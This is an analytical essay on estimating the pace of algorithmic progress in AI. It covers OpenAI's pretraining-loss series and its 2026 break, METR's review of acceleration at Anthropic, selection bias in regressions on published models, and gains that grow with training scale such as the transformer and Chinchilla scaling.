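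Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A researcher who measures progress by capability will therefore find rapid improvement in 2024 and 2025, while one who uses the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models will find almost none. Both measurements can be correct, but neither gives the rate of algorithmic progress until the researcher also accounts for compute.

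### OpenAI's loss series and the sevenfold acceleration

OpenAI's loss series on a held-out sample of its own code starts at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. It falls to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the 2026 model that OpenAI says began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) at METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit.

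The acceleration is obvious from the chart, but the figure of seven depends on treating everything before 2026 as one trend, even though the loss fell very unevenly in that period. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered it by about 0.08, roughly the total fall that the first line shows up to the break. Over the following two years, the loss only fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.902 for o3. Mowshowitz notes on the blog thezvi that pre-training had hardly improved even by GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, except in the larger GPT-4.5. If the first line started at GPT-4, it would be much flatter and the ratio would be well above seven. The second line is also uncertain because it covers less than a year.

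The sevenfold figure describes how much faster loss fell. The growth of effective compute must have accelerated by somewhat more than that in log units, because under a scaling law each further reduction in loss of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute. With an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, a fall of 0.022 a year at a loss of 0.9 corresponds to effective compute growing 1.6× a year. A fall of 0.156 a year at a loss of about 0.82 corresponds to about 45× a year.

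The early growth rate of 1.6× a year is far below the roughly 5× a year at which actual compute grew for the most compute-intensive models in the field, and that 5× excludes algorithmic progress. The exponent may be wrong, but the more natural explanation is that OpenAI's releases did not follow the largest model it could have trained. A company that learns to train more efficiently can use the gain to make a smaller, cheaper model with the same loss. If GPT-4o reached GPT-4's loss with a fraction of the compute, that was algorithmic progress, but it would appear in this series as a flat line.

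### What the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is worth

To convert the fall into effective compute, a researcher needs an exponent β and a floor E:

increase in effective compute = ((0.91 − E)/(0.76 − E))^(1/β)

OpenAI's post gives no exponent, and the company does not know the floor, so the values in the following table are illustrations rather than estimates. The last column spreads each increase over three and a half years, roughly the time from GPT-4's release to autumn 2026.

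| Floor | Exponent | Increase in effective compute | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 37× | 2.8× |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 280× | 5× |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 9,000× | 13× |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 560,000× | 44× |
| 0 | 0.15 | 3.3× | 1.4× |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 6.6× | 1.7× |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 21× | 2.4× |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 82× | 3.5× |

With the exponent held at 0.05, raising the floor from 0 to 0.5 multiplies the estimate by almost 250. Without a floor, the newer model removed about 16% of GPT-4's loss. With a floor of 0.5, GPT-4 had only 0.41 of reducible loss, and the newer model removed 37% of it. The small exponent greatly magnifies this difference when the loss reductions are converted into compute.

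Some of these combinations are much more plausible than others, because estimates of the floor and the exponent rise together. The exponent of about 0.05 comes from equations without a floor, such as those of Ho and colleagues. Hoffmann and colleagues' law has a floor and exponents of around 0.3 for parameters and data. When a developer divides compute between the two optimally, the exponent for total compute is αβ/(α + β), or about 0.15. So the rows for a floor of 0 with an exponent of 0.05 (37×) and a floor of 0.5 with an exponent of 0.15 (21×) each use a floor and an exponent from the same kind of law. The 9,000× row combines the floor of 0.5 from one kind with the exponent of 0.05 from the other.

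The same point follows from matching the slopes. Suppose a developer knows from experiments how much the loss falls per unit of log compute at a loss of 0.835, halfway between the two models. Without a floor, an exponent of 0.05 gives a fall of 0.05 × 0.835, or about 0.042. With a floor of 0.5, the reducible loss at that point is only 0.335, so the same slope requires an exponent of about 0.125. The increase in effective compute is then about 39×, close to the 37× found without a floor. The higher exponent largely offsets the effect of the floor, as it did in Ho and colleagues' regression.

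The choice of floor matters more outside the range of the data. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. With the same two matched equations, getting from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about 7× more effective compute without a floor and about 12× with a floor of 0.5. OpenAI also says that near the floor, smaller gains in loss correspond to larger leaps in the model's abilities. A slowdown in the loss curve would therefore not show that algorithmic progress had slowed.

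Even a perfect conversion would give only the growth in effective compute. To get algorithmic progress, a researcher has to divide that by the growth in actual compute, which OpenAI's post does not include either. If OpenAI's training compute had grown tenfold between the two models, a 37× increase in effective compute would leave 3.7× for better methods, or about 1.5× a year, while a 9,000× increase would leave 900×, or about 7× a year. Anthropic has disclosed slightly more. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. That is only an upper limit, but such limits for every model in a loss series would rule out part of the wider range of answers.

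### Doubts about the series and explanations for the break

The oldest part of the series may not be comparable with the rest. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures might not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it usually needs fewer tokens for the same text, and each token is harder to predict. Suppose it produced 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be equivalent to about 0.86 on the old tokenizer, so the loss would have fallen by 0.05 after GPT-4, when it appears to have stayed flat.

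A correction of that size would lower the ratio between the two trends from seven to roughly four. It would not remove the 2026 break, which came long after the tokenizer changed. A standard solution is to report bits per byte, which divides the model's total error by the length of the text in bytes and so does not depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested this for comparisons between companies. Microsoft could already compare its models with OpenAI's, since it uses the same tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Its MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol.

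The test set is another concern. OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out data, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. Chance seems an unlikely explanation for the break, because every model is tested on the same text, and an unusually easy or hard sample shifts all the losses in much the same way. A change in the training data is a more plausible explanation. If OpenAI added much more code in 2026, the loss on code would fall faster than the loss on other text. OpenAI also warns that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. A second loss series on ordinary prose would show how much of the break is specific to code.

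OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend in 2026, but general capability indices do not. On 5 December, METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a benchmark score also depends on what the model achieves over a long chain of reasoning. A model could therefore improve a lot on one measure and much less on the other. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the earlier contrast between o3 and GPT-4.5.

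OpenAI attributes the break mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, though it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The forum user gw makes a similar case from public information in *gw's Shortform* (2026), and criticises METR for leaving that information out. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, the company could then quickly use the compute it had accumulated. gw considers this the default explanation, which other explanations need to improve on, but does not claim it is certain.

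If that account is right, the break is weak evidence of how fast researchers were finding better methods. Suppose methods improved at a steady 3× a year, but pre-training problems kept two years of improvements out of a company's models. When the company solved the problems, it released the whole 9-fold gain over four months. A regression on release dates would show no progress for two years and then a rate of 9³, or about 730× a year. The average rate from GPT-4 to the latest model is a better guide to the underlying pace than the rate before or after the break. However, the average would hide a real acceleration in the last few months, and the series is too short to distinguish an acceleration from the release of a backlog.

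## Which models enter the sample

Historical estimates also depend on which models researchers compare. A same-score comparison uses the few models that happen to perform alike, and a regression uses whatever models developers trained, published and documented. Neither sample is random, and how models enter it can change the estimated rate.

### Models with nearly the same score

To compare models with equal losses, a researcher first has to choose a loss. In the first version of their paper, Ho and colleagues chose three reference models and looked at other models whose losses fell in a band around that of each reference model. The last column converts the width of each band into years of progress, assuming that loss falls by 0.105 a year.

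| Reference model | Band of losses | Halving time | Factor per year | Width of band in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2.87 to 3.06 | 14.9 months | 1.7× | 1.8 |
| GPT-2 | 2.79 to 2.93 | 5.9 months | 4.1× | 1.3 |
| Gopher | 1.87 to 2.32 | 6.9 months | 3.3× | 4.3 |

The first two bands overlap, yet one gives an estimate of 1.7× a year and the other 4.1×. Progress is very unlikely to have differed that much at almost the same level of performance, so the gap probably comes from which few models fell in each band. In the Gopher band, the difference in performance between the strongest and weakest models equals as much as four years of progress at constant compute. If the newer models are the weaker ones, part of the apparent reduction in compute comes from accepting worse performance.

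The paper's appendix describes the savings as 5-fold to 100-fold "per year". This must be an error, because savings that large take about three years at these halving times. Ho and colleagues did not rely on this method, partly because its results depend heavily on the reference model and partly because they knew the training compute of few later models that matched the reference model's performance.

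Short gaps between releases make the problem much worse. Scher's rate of about 30,000× a year came from models that scored at least 45 on the Artificial Analysis index. Two models released less than three months apart, with a tenfold difference in compute, are enough to produce a rate like that. If one compute figure is wrong by a factor of three, the yearly rate is wrong by a factor of 81 when the models are three months apart, 3 when they are a year apart, and about 1.25 when five years apart.

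In the Epoch AI survey, Ho suggests treating the extreme rates as outliers and looking at the median, but admits that these rates undermine trust in the method. A median also can't remove an error that affects most of the comparisons. Suppose methods improve 3× a year and the most efficient developer needs a third of the compute an average developer does. If the older model comes from an average developer and the newer one, two years later, from the most efficient, compute falls 27-fold, which gives an estimated rate of 5.2× a year. This could easily happen, because a company racing to be first at some level of performance has little reason to save compute, while the later models that set records for low compute are efficient by definition.

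Ho's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b avoids the problem of short gaps, since the models came out about five years apart. Both models used the same amount of training compute, so Ho had to convert the difference in their MMLU scores into compute. Ho did this using the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU score among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. The result is a compute saving of 2× to 5× a year, or roughly 30-fold to 3,000-fold in total.

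The main weakness is the conversion. Successive GPT models probably had better methods as well as more compute, so the conversion overestimates the effect of compute and underestimates the saving. But gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model with post-training that GPT-3 never had, which makes the gain from better pre-training look too large. The comparison is good evidence that progress has been fast, but one pair of models is too few to estimate the rate precisely.

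### Developers know how good their methods are

A regression still depends on how much compute developers chose to use, even though it doesn't need a reference level. Developers make that choice with some knowledge of how good their methods are, for instance from small experiments. Whitfill argues that this can bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction.

Whitfill starts from the standard equation and gives each developer a hidden advantage, ε, in how well it uses data. A developer with an ε of 0.7 gets about twice as much out of its data as the average developer at that date, since e^0.7 is about 2. On average, ε is zero and unrelated to the date. To keep the algebra short, Whitfill assumes that the model has practically unlimited parameters and that the loss floor is zero:

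ln L = ln B − β ln D − τ_D·Y − βε

Nobody records ε, so a researcher has to fit the equation without the last term. If developers with larger datasets also tend to have better methods, the regression attributes the whole improvement to the larger datasets. The estimated slope is then too high and, as in the simplified model of the standard regression, the time trend is too low.

The size of the error depends on three quantities:

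- g is the yearly growth of ln D.
- V is the variance of ln D around that trend.
- c is the covariance between ln D and ε.

In a large sample,

estimated slope = β × (1 + c/V)

error in the estimated rate = −(τ_D/β + g) × c/(V + c)

Whitfill proves that the error has the opposite sign to c if datasets grow over time, more data lowers the loss, methods improve, and c is greater than −V. The last condition excludes cases where developers with more data have methods so much worse that the extra data gives them no advantage.

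The ratio c/V describes how efficiency varies with dataset size among developers at the same date. Here is what happens when true progress is 2.7× a year and datasets also grow 2.7× a year:

| c/V | Efficiency of a developer with twice as much data as another | Estimated progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19% higher | 1.8× |
| 0 | the same | 2.7× |
| −0.25 | 16% lower | 5.3× |
| −0.5 | 29% lower | 20× |

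These efficiency differences are small compared with the gaps of up to 61-fold between developers in the *"Secret Sauce"* study, so a lot of hidden variation could be related to compute.

Whitfill gives a plausible story for bias in each direction. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best methods, because skill at building data pipelines goes together with other technical skills. Estimates of progress would then be too low. Alternatively, developers with better methods may use less data because they need less, which would make the estimates too high. Whitfill imagines that Anthropic's methods are so much better than xAI's that Anthropic can release the better model with only a modest dataset. If Anthropic only cares about being ahead, it has no reason to use more.

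Publication bias can also raise estimates. A very large model can be published even if its methods are ordinary, but a small model generally needs unusually good methods to be publishable. Small models in the literature will therefore tend to have better methods than large ones, even if developers chose their compute at random. Ho and colleagues may have added to this effect, because when a paper presented ten or more models, they included only some, giving priority to those with the lowest perplexity.

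The direction probably varies between samples. The first story seems more likely when a dataset mixes university groups with large companies, since the companies had more of every resource, and the second among a few leading companies competing to release the best model.

Whitfill also ran simulations with the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data. Whitfill set true progress in data efficiency at 45% a year in log terms (about 1.6×), roughly half of what Ho and colleagues had found, and the true exponent at 0.37. Each model's hidden advantage came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to half the average efficiency gain since the reference year. Whitfill ran 1,000 simulations for each level of correlation between the hidden advantages and dataset size.

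| Correlation between hidden advantage and dataset size | Estimated progress in log terms | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 1.2× |
| 0 | 45% | 1.6× |
| −0.5 | 93% | 2.5× |

Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers seriously because they depend on an assumption about how much developers differ. The simulation still shows that, with the dates and dataset sizes of a real study, a moderate correlation can produce a large error.

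### Is progress overstated by a factor of nine?

To get a first idea of the actual bias, Whitfill compared two estimates of the data exponent. Controlled experiments, which rule out selection bias by keeping the methods fixed, give about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. The rate of progress is the time coefficient divided by the exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high in log terms. With the experimental exponent, estimated progress in data efficiency would fall from 2.5× a year (0.036/0.040 in log terms) to 1.1× (0.036/0.37), and the compute requirement would take about seven years to halve.

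Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and it has two serious problems. The first is that the exponents come from different kinds of law. The 0.37 comes from a law with a loss floor and describes how fast the removable part of the loss falls, while the 0.04 comes from a law without a floor and describes the whole loss. If the floor makes up half of the loss, the 0.37 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.19 on the whole loss, and if it makes up two thirds, to about 0.12. The factor of nine between the exponents then shrinks to between three and five.

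Ho and colleagues gave little weight to the missing floor as an explanation for their low exponents, because adding a floor barely changed the exponents. This was a weak test, because the floor they estimated for WikiText-103 was almost exactly zero, which made the equations with and without a floor practically identical. A realistic floor could have changed the exponents much more.

The second problem is that Whitfill corrects the exponent but not the time coefficient, although the algebra in the note's own appendix shows that selection biases both. If the exponent is too low by 0.33, the time coefficient is too high by 0.33 × g, which gives

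corrected time coefficient = 0.036 − 0.33 × g

The corrected coefficient is negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, which they certainly did. Working backwards from Whitfill's simulation results implies that datasets in Ho and colleagues' data grew about 2.6× a year, or a g of 0.95. The corrected coefficient would then be about −0.28, and dividing by 0.37 gives −0.75. This would imply the absurd result that developers became about 50% worse at using data each year.

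Selection bias therefore can't explain the whole difference between the exponents. That explanation would also require a developer with ten times as much data as its competitors to use it almost eight times less efficiently, which is implausible.

Earlier experiments partly support Ho and colleagues' explanation that very different exponents are hard to tell apart over the range of their data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted a law without a floor to models trained with fixed methods, and found an exponent of about 0.048 for total compute. Ho and colleagues describe their result as roughly 1/20, which would be nearly the same. However, if a developer divides compute optimally, Ho and colleagues' two exponents of 0.068 and 0.040 combine to about 0.025. This differs from Kaplan and colleagues' figure by a factor of about two, much less than a factor of nine.

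A twofold error would still matter. In Whitfill's equation, with datasets growing 2.6× a year, a true data exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.04 would lower progress in data efficiency from 2.5× to 1.7× a year, and an exponent of 0.08 would imply no progress. The comparisons at equal loss show that methods did improve, so the true exponent must be below 0.08. But the regression cannot give a precise rate, because small changes in the exponent have such large effects.

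In the Epoch AI survey, Ho repeats the factor of nine and calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 study. The argument is a strong objection to the study's precision, but the factor of nine is not justified, and the direction of the bias remains unknown. Whitfill thinks the same difficulty affects almost every estimate from observational data, and recommends experiments or a source of variation in compute unrelated to the quality of the methods.

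### Several models from one paper

A dataset can also contain less information than its size suggests, because models from the same paper usually share methods, data and test procedures. Ho and colleagues originally collected 14 models from the paper on OPT, a family of open models from Meta. A regression that treats these as 14 independent results will underestimate the uncertainty.

As a check, Ho and colleagues included all the models instead of at most three per paper, and found a correlation of about 0.45 between errors within a paper. The halving time was 8.1 months (95% interval 2.9 to 13.8), or 2.8× per year (1.8× to 18×). The central estimate was close to the original 8.4 months, but the upper end of the original yearly range was only 6.3×.

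They describe the correlation as not very strong, but it is strong enough to matter. For estimating how good a paper's methods are overall, 14 results with a correlation of 0.45 give about as much information as two independent results, and three give about as much as 1.6. The limit of three models per paper therefore loses little of this information.

The limit loses comparisons between model sizes. Models from one paper often share a training recipe, so the differences between them mostly show the effect of compute rather than hidden differences in quality. The check with all models gives these comparisons more weight. If selection between papers had severely flattened the slope, the exponents should have risen noticeably in this check, but the parameter exponent only rose from 0.068 to 0.076 and the data exponent fell from 0.040 to 0.031. This is mild evidence against a large bias that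 inflates estimates of progress. The evidence is weaker for the data exponent because developers often train every size of model on the same text.

### Subsamples and excluded models

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the arrival of the transformer explained their result by fitting the equation to the 127 models with other architectures. The halving time was 8.8 months, close to the main estimate, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means the compute requirement grows.

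The interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months is hard to interpret because halving time is a poor measure when progress may be close to zero. As progress slows, the halving time grows without limit, and when progress turns into decline, it jumps to a large negative number. The interval therefore includes progress so fast that the halving time is a few days, but excludes zero progress. An interval for the yearly growth rate would not have this problem. With either measure, the subsample is too small to show whether progress without the transformer was as fast.

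Excluding unusual models can also change what the estimate measures. Ho and colleagues left out models that retrieve text and models whose architecture came from an automated search. Excluding them makes the regression more coherent, but some of these techniques are algorithmic improvements, and the estimate omits any reduction in compute that came from them.

### Models that developers never released

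Public records contain few unreleased models. Developers are more likely to shelve a large model if it disappoints, so the large models that reach the public probably have better methods than a typical large training run. This selection makes estimates of progress too low, by Whitfill's theorem. Developers may also withhold their strongest models for months, which distorts the recent trend if the length of the delay changes.

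METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could include such models because its researchers had access to a company's internal results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks and training compute. They measured capability with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that this is as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

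Anthropic had given a lower figure of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed the difference to having included new unreleased models. METR calls these Models 2, 3 and 4, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training finished between July and October 2026.

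The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is well within the statistical uncertainty. The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend, because they rule out a single jump at Mythos, as thezvi points out. The choice of companies affected the estimate more, lowering it to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

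These differences grow when a researcher converts them into algorithmic progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The last column applies each figure to the round numbers behind the main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and assumes that both the growth of compute and the effect of compute on capability stay the same:

| Sample | Pace relative to before October 2025 | Implied algorithmic progress per year |
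|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest models | 1.7 | about 60× |
| With the newest unreleased models | 1.9 | about 110× |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 | about 20× |

The rates in the last column are only illustrative and are probably too high, since reinforcement learning may have increased the effect of compute. But they show that a fairly small disagreement about acceleration can lead to a fivefold disagreement about algorithmic progress.

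Including unreleased models for only part of the period can also bias an estimate. If a company's internal models have always been ahead of its public ones, adding only the recent internal models creates an apparent acceleration. Older unreleased models seem to be much scarcer in METR's data, and The Indian Express names only one, from 2022. Inconsistent dating can have a similar effect. Suppose a researcher dates released models by their release and an unreleased model by the end of its training, three months before it would have come out. Fifteen months of progress would then appear to have taken twelve, and a true 1.5-fold acceleration would look like a 1.9-fold one.

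Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analytical choices. According to Infobae, METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. Outsiders can't easily test these possibilities because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

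## Gains that depend on the scale of training

A single yearly rate of algorithmic progress makes sense only if each innovation reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. For example, an optimizer that halves the compute for a training run of 10¹⁸ FLOP would also have to halve it for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The standard regression assumes this. If the assumption is wrong, researchers can measure rapid progress over years with no new innovations.

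### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose the reducible loss (the part above the loss floor) falls with training compute C as K × C^(−a) for an old method and as M × C^(−b) for a new one, where b is larger than a. The two methods reach the same loss when

K × C_old^(−a) = M × C_new^(−b)

Solving for C_new shows that it is proportional to C_old^(a/b), so the compute-equivalent gain is

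C_old/C_new = constant × C_old^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute. It grows as C_new^(b/a − 1) in terms of the new model's compute, which is what developers pay for.

For example, let a be 0.06 and b be 0.09. Developers switch to the new method in year 0, when both methods are equally good, and then quadruple their compute every year without improving the method further. Since b/a − 1 is 0.5, the gain over the old method grows as the square root of the new model's compute.

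| Year | Compute of the new model | Compute the old method would need | Gain over the old method | Gain over the new method of year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1× | 1× |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 2× | 1× |
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 4× | 1× |
| 3 | 64 | 512 | 8× | 1× |
| 4 | 256 | 4,096 | 16× | 1× |

Progress is 2× a year when measured against the old method and zero when measured against the new one. Both measurements are correct, and more data would not make them agree because they use different baselines.

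At a fixed level of performance, the compute requirement falls only once. The new method needs 4 units of compute to match the old method with 8, and three years later it still needs 4. A researcher sees the yearly doubling only by comparing the methods at a higher level of performance each year. The standard regression, which fits the same exponents to old and new methods, will probably attribute at least part of this growing advantage to the date.

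### Most innovations save little compute

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested the assumption experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations on a small transformer, reverting one component at a time to an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach a fixed loss on held-out text.

| Change | Compute saving |
|---|---|
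| Normalizing signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer instead of SGD, an older and simpler one | 1.67× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization, instead of layer normalization | 1.09× |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05× |

Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from an LSTM to a transformer, predicts a total of 21.7×, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9× when they compared the complete modern transformer with their LSTM. The innovations presumably overlap, so a change that stabilises training helps less if another change has already stabilised it. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will therefore tend to overestimate progress.

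The size of the shortfall depends on how the gain is estimated. Lines fitted to many training runs give 7.9×, while individual training curves give 5.9×. The gain from changes made to the transformer since 2017 looks smaller still. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the first version of the paper reported a combined gain of only 1.3× for these changes, compared with 3.5× from multiplying their separate gains. The current version reports 2.7× from individual training curves. All these figures are far smaller than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues extrapolated from their regression.

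### Transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs

Gundlach and colleagues then trained a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer and a single-layer LSTM at a range of sizes. The retro transformer used older versions of the activation function, normalization, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. Each kind of model got the same amount of learning-rate tuning.

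They subtracted an assumed loss floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute, from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. At a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. The retro transformer had almost the same exponent as the modern one, so the changes since 2017 seem to cut the compute needed by about the same factor at every scale. The same was true of the switch from SGD to Adam.

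With compute growing 4.1× a year, exponents of 0.067 and 0.093 imply that the gain over the LSTM grows by about 73% a year. The paper's own figure is 63%, for a series of modern transformers with a mixture-of-experts design. It assumes that this design saves a factor of 2 over an ordinary transformer at every scale, so the same series has a constant gain of 2× over ordinary transformers.

Earlier evidence on whether architecture changes the scaling exponent is mixed. The paper cites several studies that found little difference between architectures or optimizers, and one on speech data in which transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs. Ho and colleagues had also warned that their 22,000× estimate ignores how gains depend on scale.

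### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

A better way to divide compute between parameters and data can also save more compute at larger scales. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute for a bigger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model and its training text should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues' rule gives 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues' gives 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much text. Later researchers traced Kaplan and colleagues' error to their small models, their way of counting parameters, and their use of the same length of warm-up at the start of training for every model.

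Gundlach and colleagues calculated the saving by assuming that Hoffmann and colleagues' law is true and that developers had followed the Kaplan rule:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

For each amount of compute C, these equations give the loss under the Kaplan rule. The saving is C divided by the least compute that could reach the same loss. Working through the formula gives these values:

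| Compute under the Kaplan rule | Saving from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.1× |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2× |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.4× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18× |

The saving grows with compute even though both columns use the same scaling law with the same exponents. The Kaplan rule is nearly right at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the split it recommends gets further from the best one as compute grows.

The larger values probably overstate what developers gained because, as the paper acknowledges, it is unclear who followed the Kaplan rule. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. For that much compute, the rule recommends about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The formula gives a compute saving of about 11× over the recommended split, but only about 3× over the split OpenAI used. The 3× figure is within the 2× to 4× range that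 Ho and colleagues calculated for the largest models of their time.

### Accounting for a factor of 22,000

Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate for notable models of 2023, and combined all the gains. The total has fallen by half since the first version of the paper in 2025:

| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Largest LSTM trained | 11.2 million parameters | 20.5 million parameters |
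| LSTM to modern transformer, reducible loss of 3.4 | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| LSTM to modern transformer, reducible loss of 2.5 | 26× | 29× |
| LSTM to transformer at 2017 compute | 91× | 77× |
| LSTM to transformer under the Kaplan rule, at 2023 compute | 725× | 352× |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 3.7× |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 2.6× |
| Total at 2023 compute | 6,930× | 3,360× |

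The whole reduction comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The measured gaps at small scale are slightly larger in the current version, but the gap grows by a factor of 3.7 between the two thresholds, instead of 4.1. Because the lines diverge more slowly, extending them to 2023 gives a smaller number. The larger LSTMs are the most likely reason for the change in slope.

The transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88% of the 3,360× total on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000× is 6.5 times larger. The total excludes tokenizers (1.68×) and better data (up to 3×) because the literature offers only rough estimates, which were judged too uncertain. Including them could close most of the gap.

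The periods don't quite match either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes the 22,000× as progress from 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated it for 2014 to 2023. Over nine years, 22,000× is equivalent to 3.0× a year and 3,360× to 2.5× a year. Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, 3,360× is equivalent to 2.1× a year.

This rough agreement makes it plausible that the regression was largely measuring the growing advantage of two old inventions, but it does not confirm either total. The first version's figure was twice as large and also seemed to account for most of the 22,000×, and the regression's interval is so wide that a much smaller total would have fitted too.

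### How large was the transformer's gain?

The two studies' estimates for the transformer alone differ by more than their totals suggest. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 7.2× (3.3× to 45.7×) for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP and 6.6× (3.2× to 28.2×) for runs of 10²² FLOP. The experiments imply 77× at 2017 compute, which is above both intervals, and 352× at 2023 compute, even with the inefficient Kaplan rule. Sanderson and colleagues (2025), whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimated 20× to 50× at about 10¹⁹ FLOP.

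The paper presents its 2017 figure as only slightly above earlier estimates, including a 60× gain that it attributes to Ho and colleagues. That appears to be a mistake, because the 61× gain that Ho and colleagues mention is Hernandez and Brown's result for machine translation, where a 2017 transformer matched a different kind of model from 2014. Ho and colleagues' own central estimate is about a tenth of the experimental figure.

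Ho and colleagues could hardly have found a gain that grows with scale, because their equation lets the transformer lower the predicted loss only by a constant percentage, estimated at 4.6%, and gives transformers the same exponents as other models. Any further advantage at larger scales has to appear in those common exponents or the time trend. The 7.2× estimate is therefore weak evidence against the larger figures, but it doesn't support them either.

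### Five orders of magnitude beyond the data

In the Epoch AI survey, Ho objects that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, to infer gains at scales up to 10²³ FLOP. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude and notes that scale dependence might itself change with scale.

The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. If a transformer trained with 10²² FLOP is 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, the matching LSTM would need 10²⁵ FLOP, about eight orders of magnitude more than any LSTM in the experiments. The fit starts at 10¹⁶ FLOP, so it covers only about one order of magnitude of compute for LSTMs.

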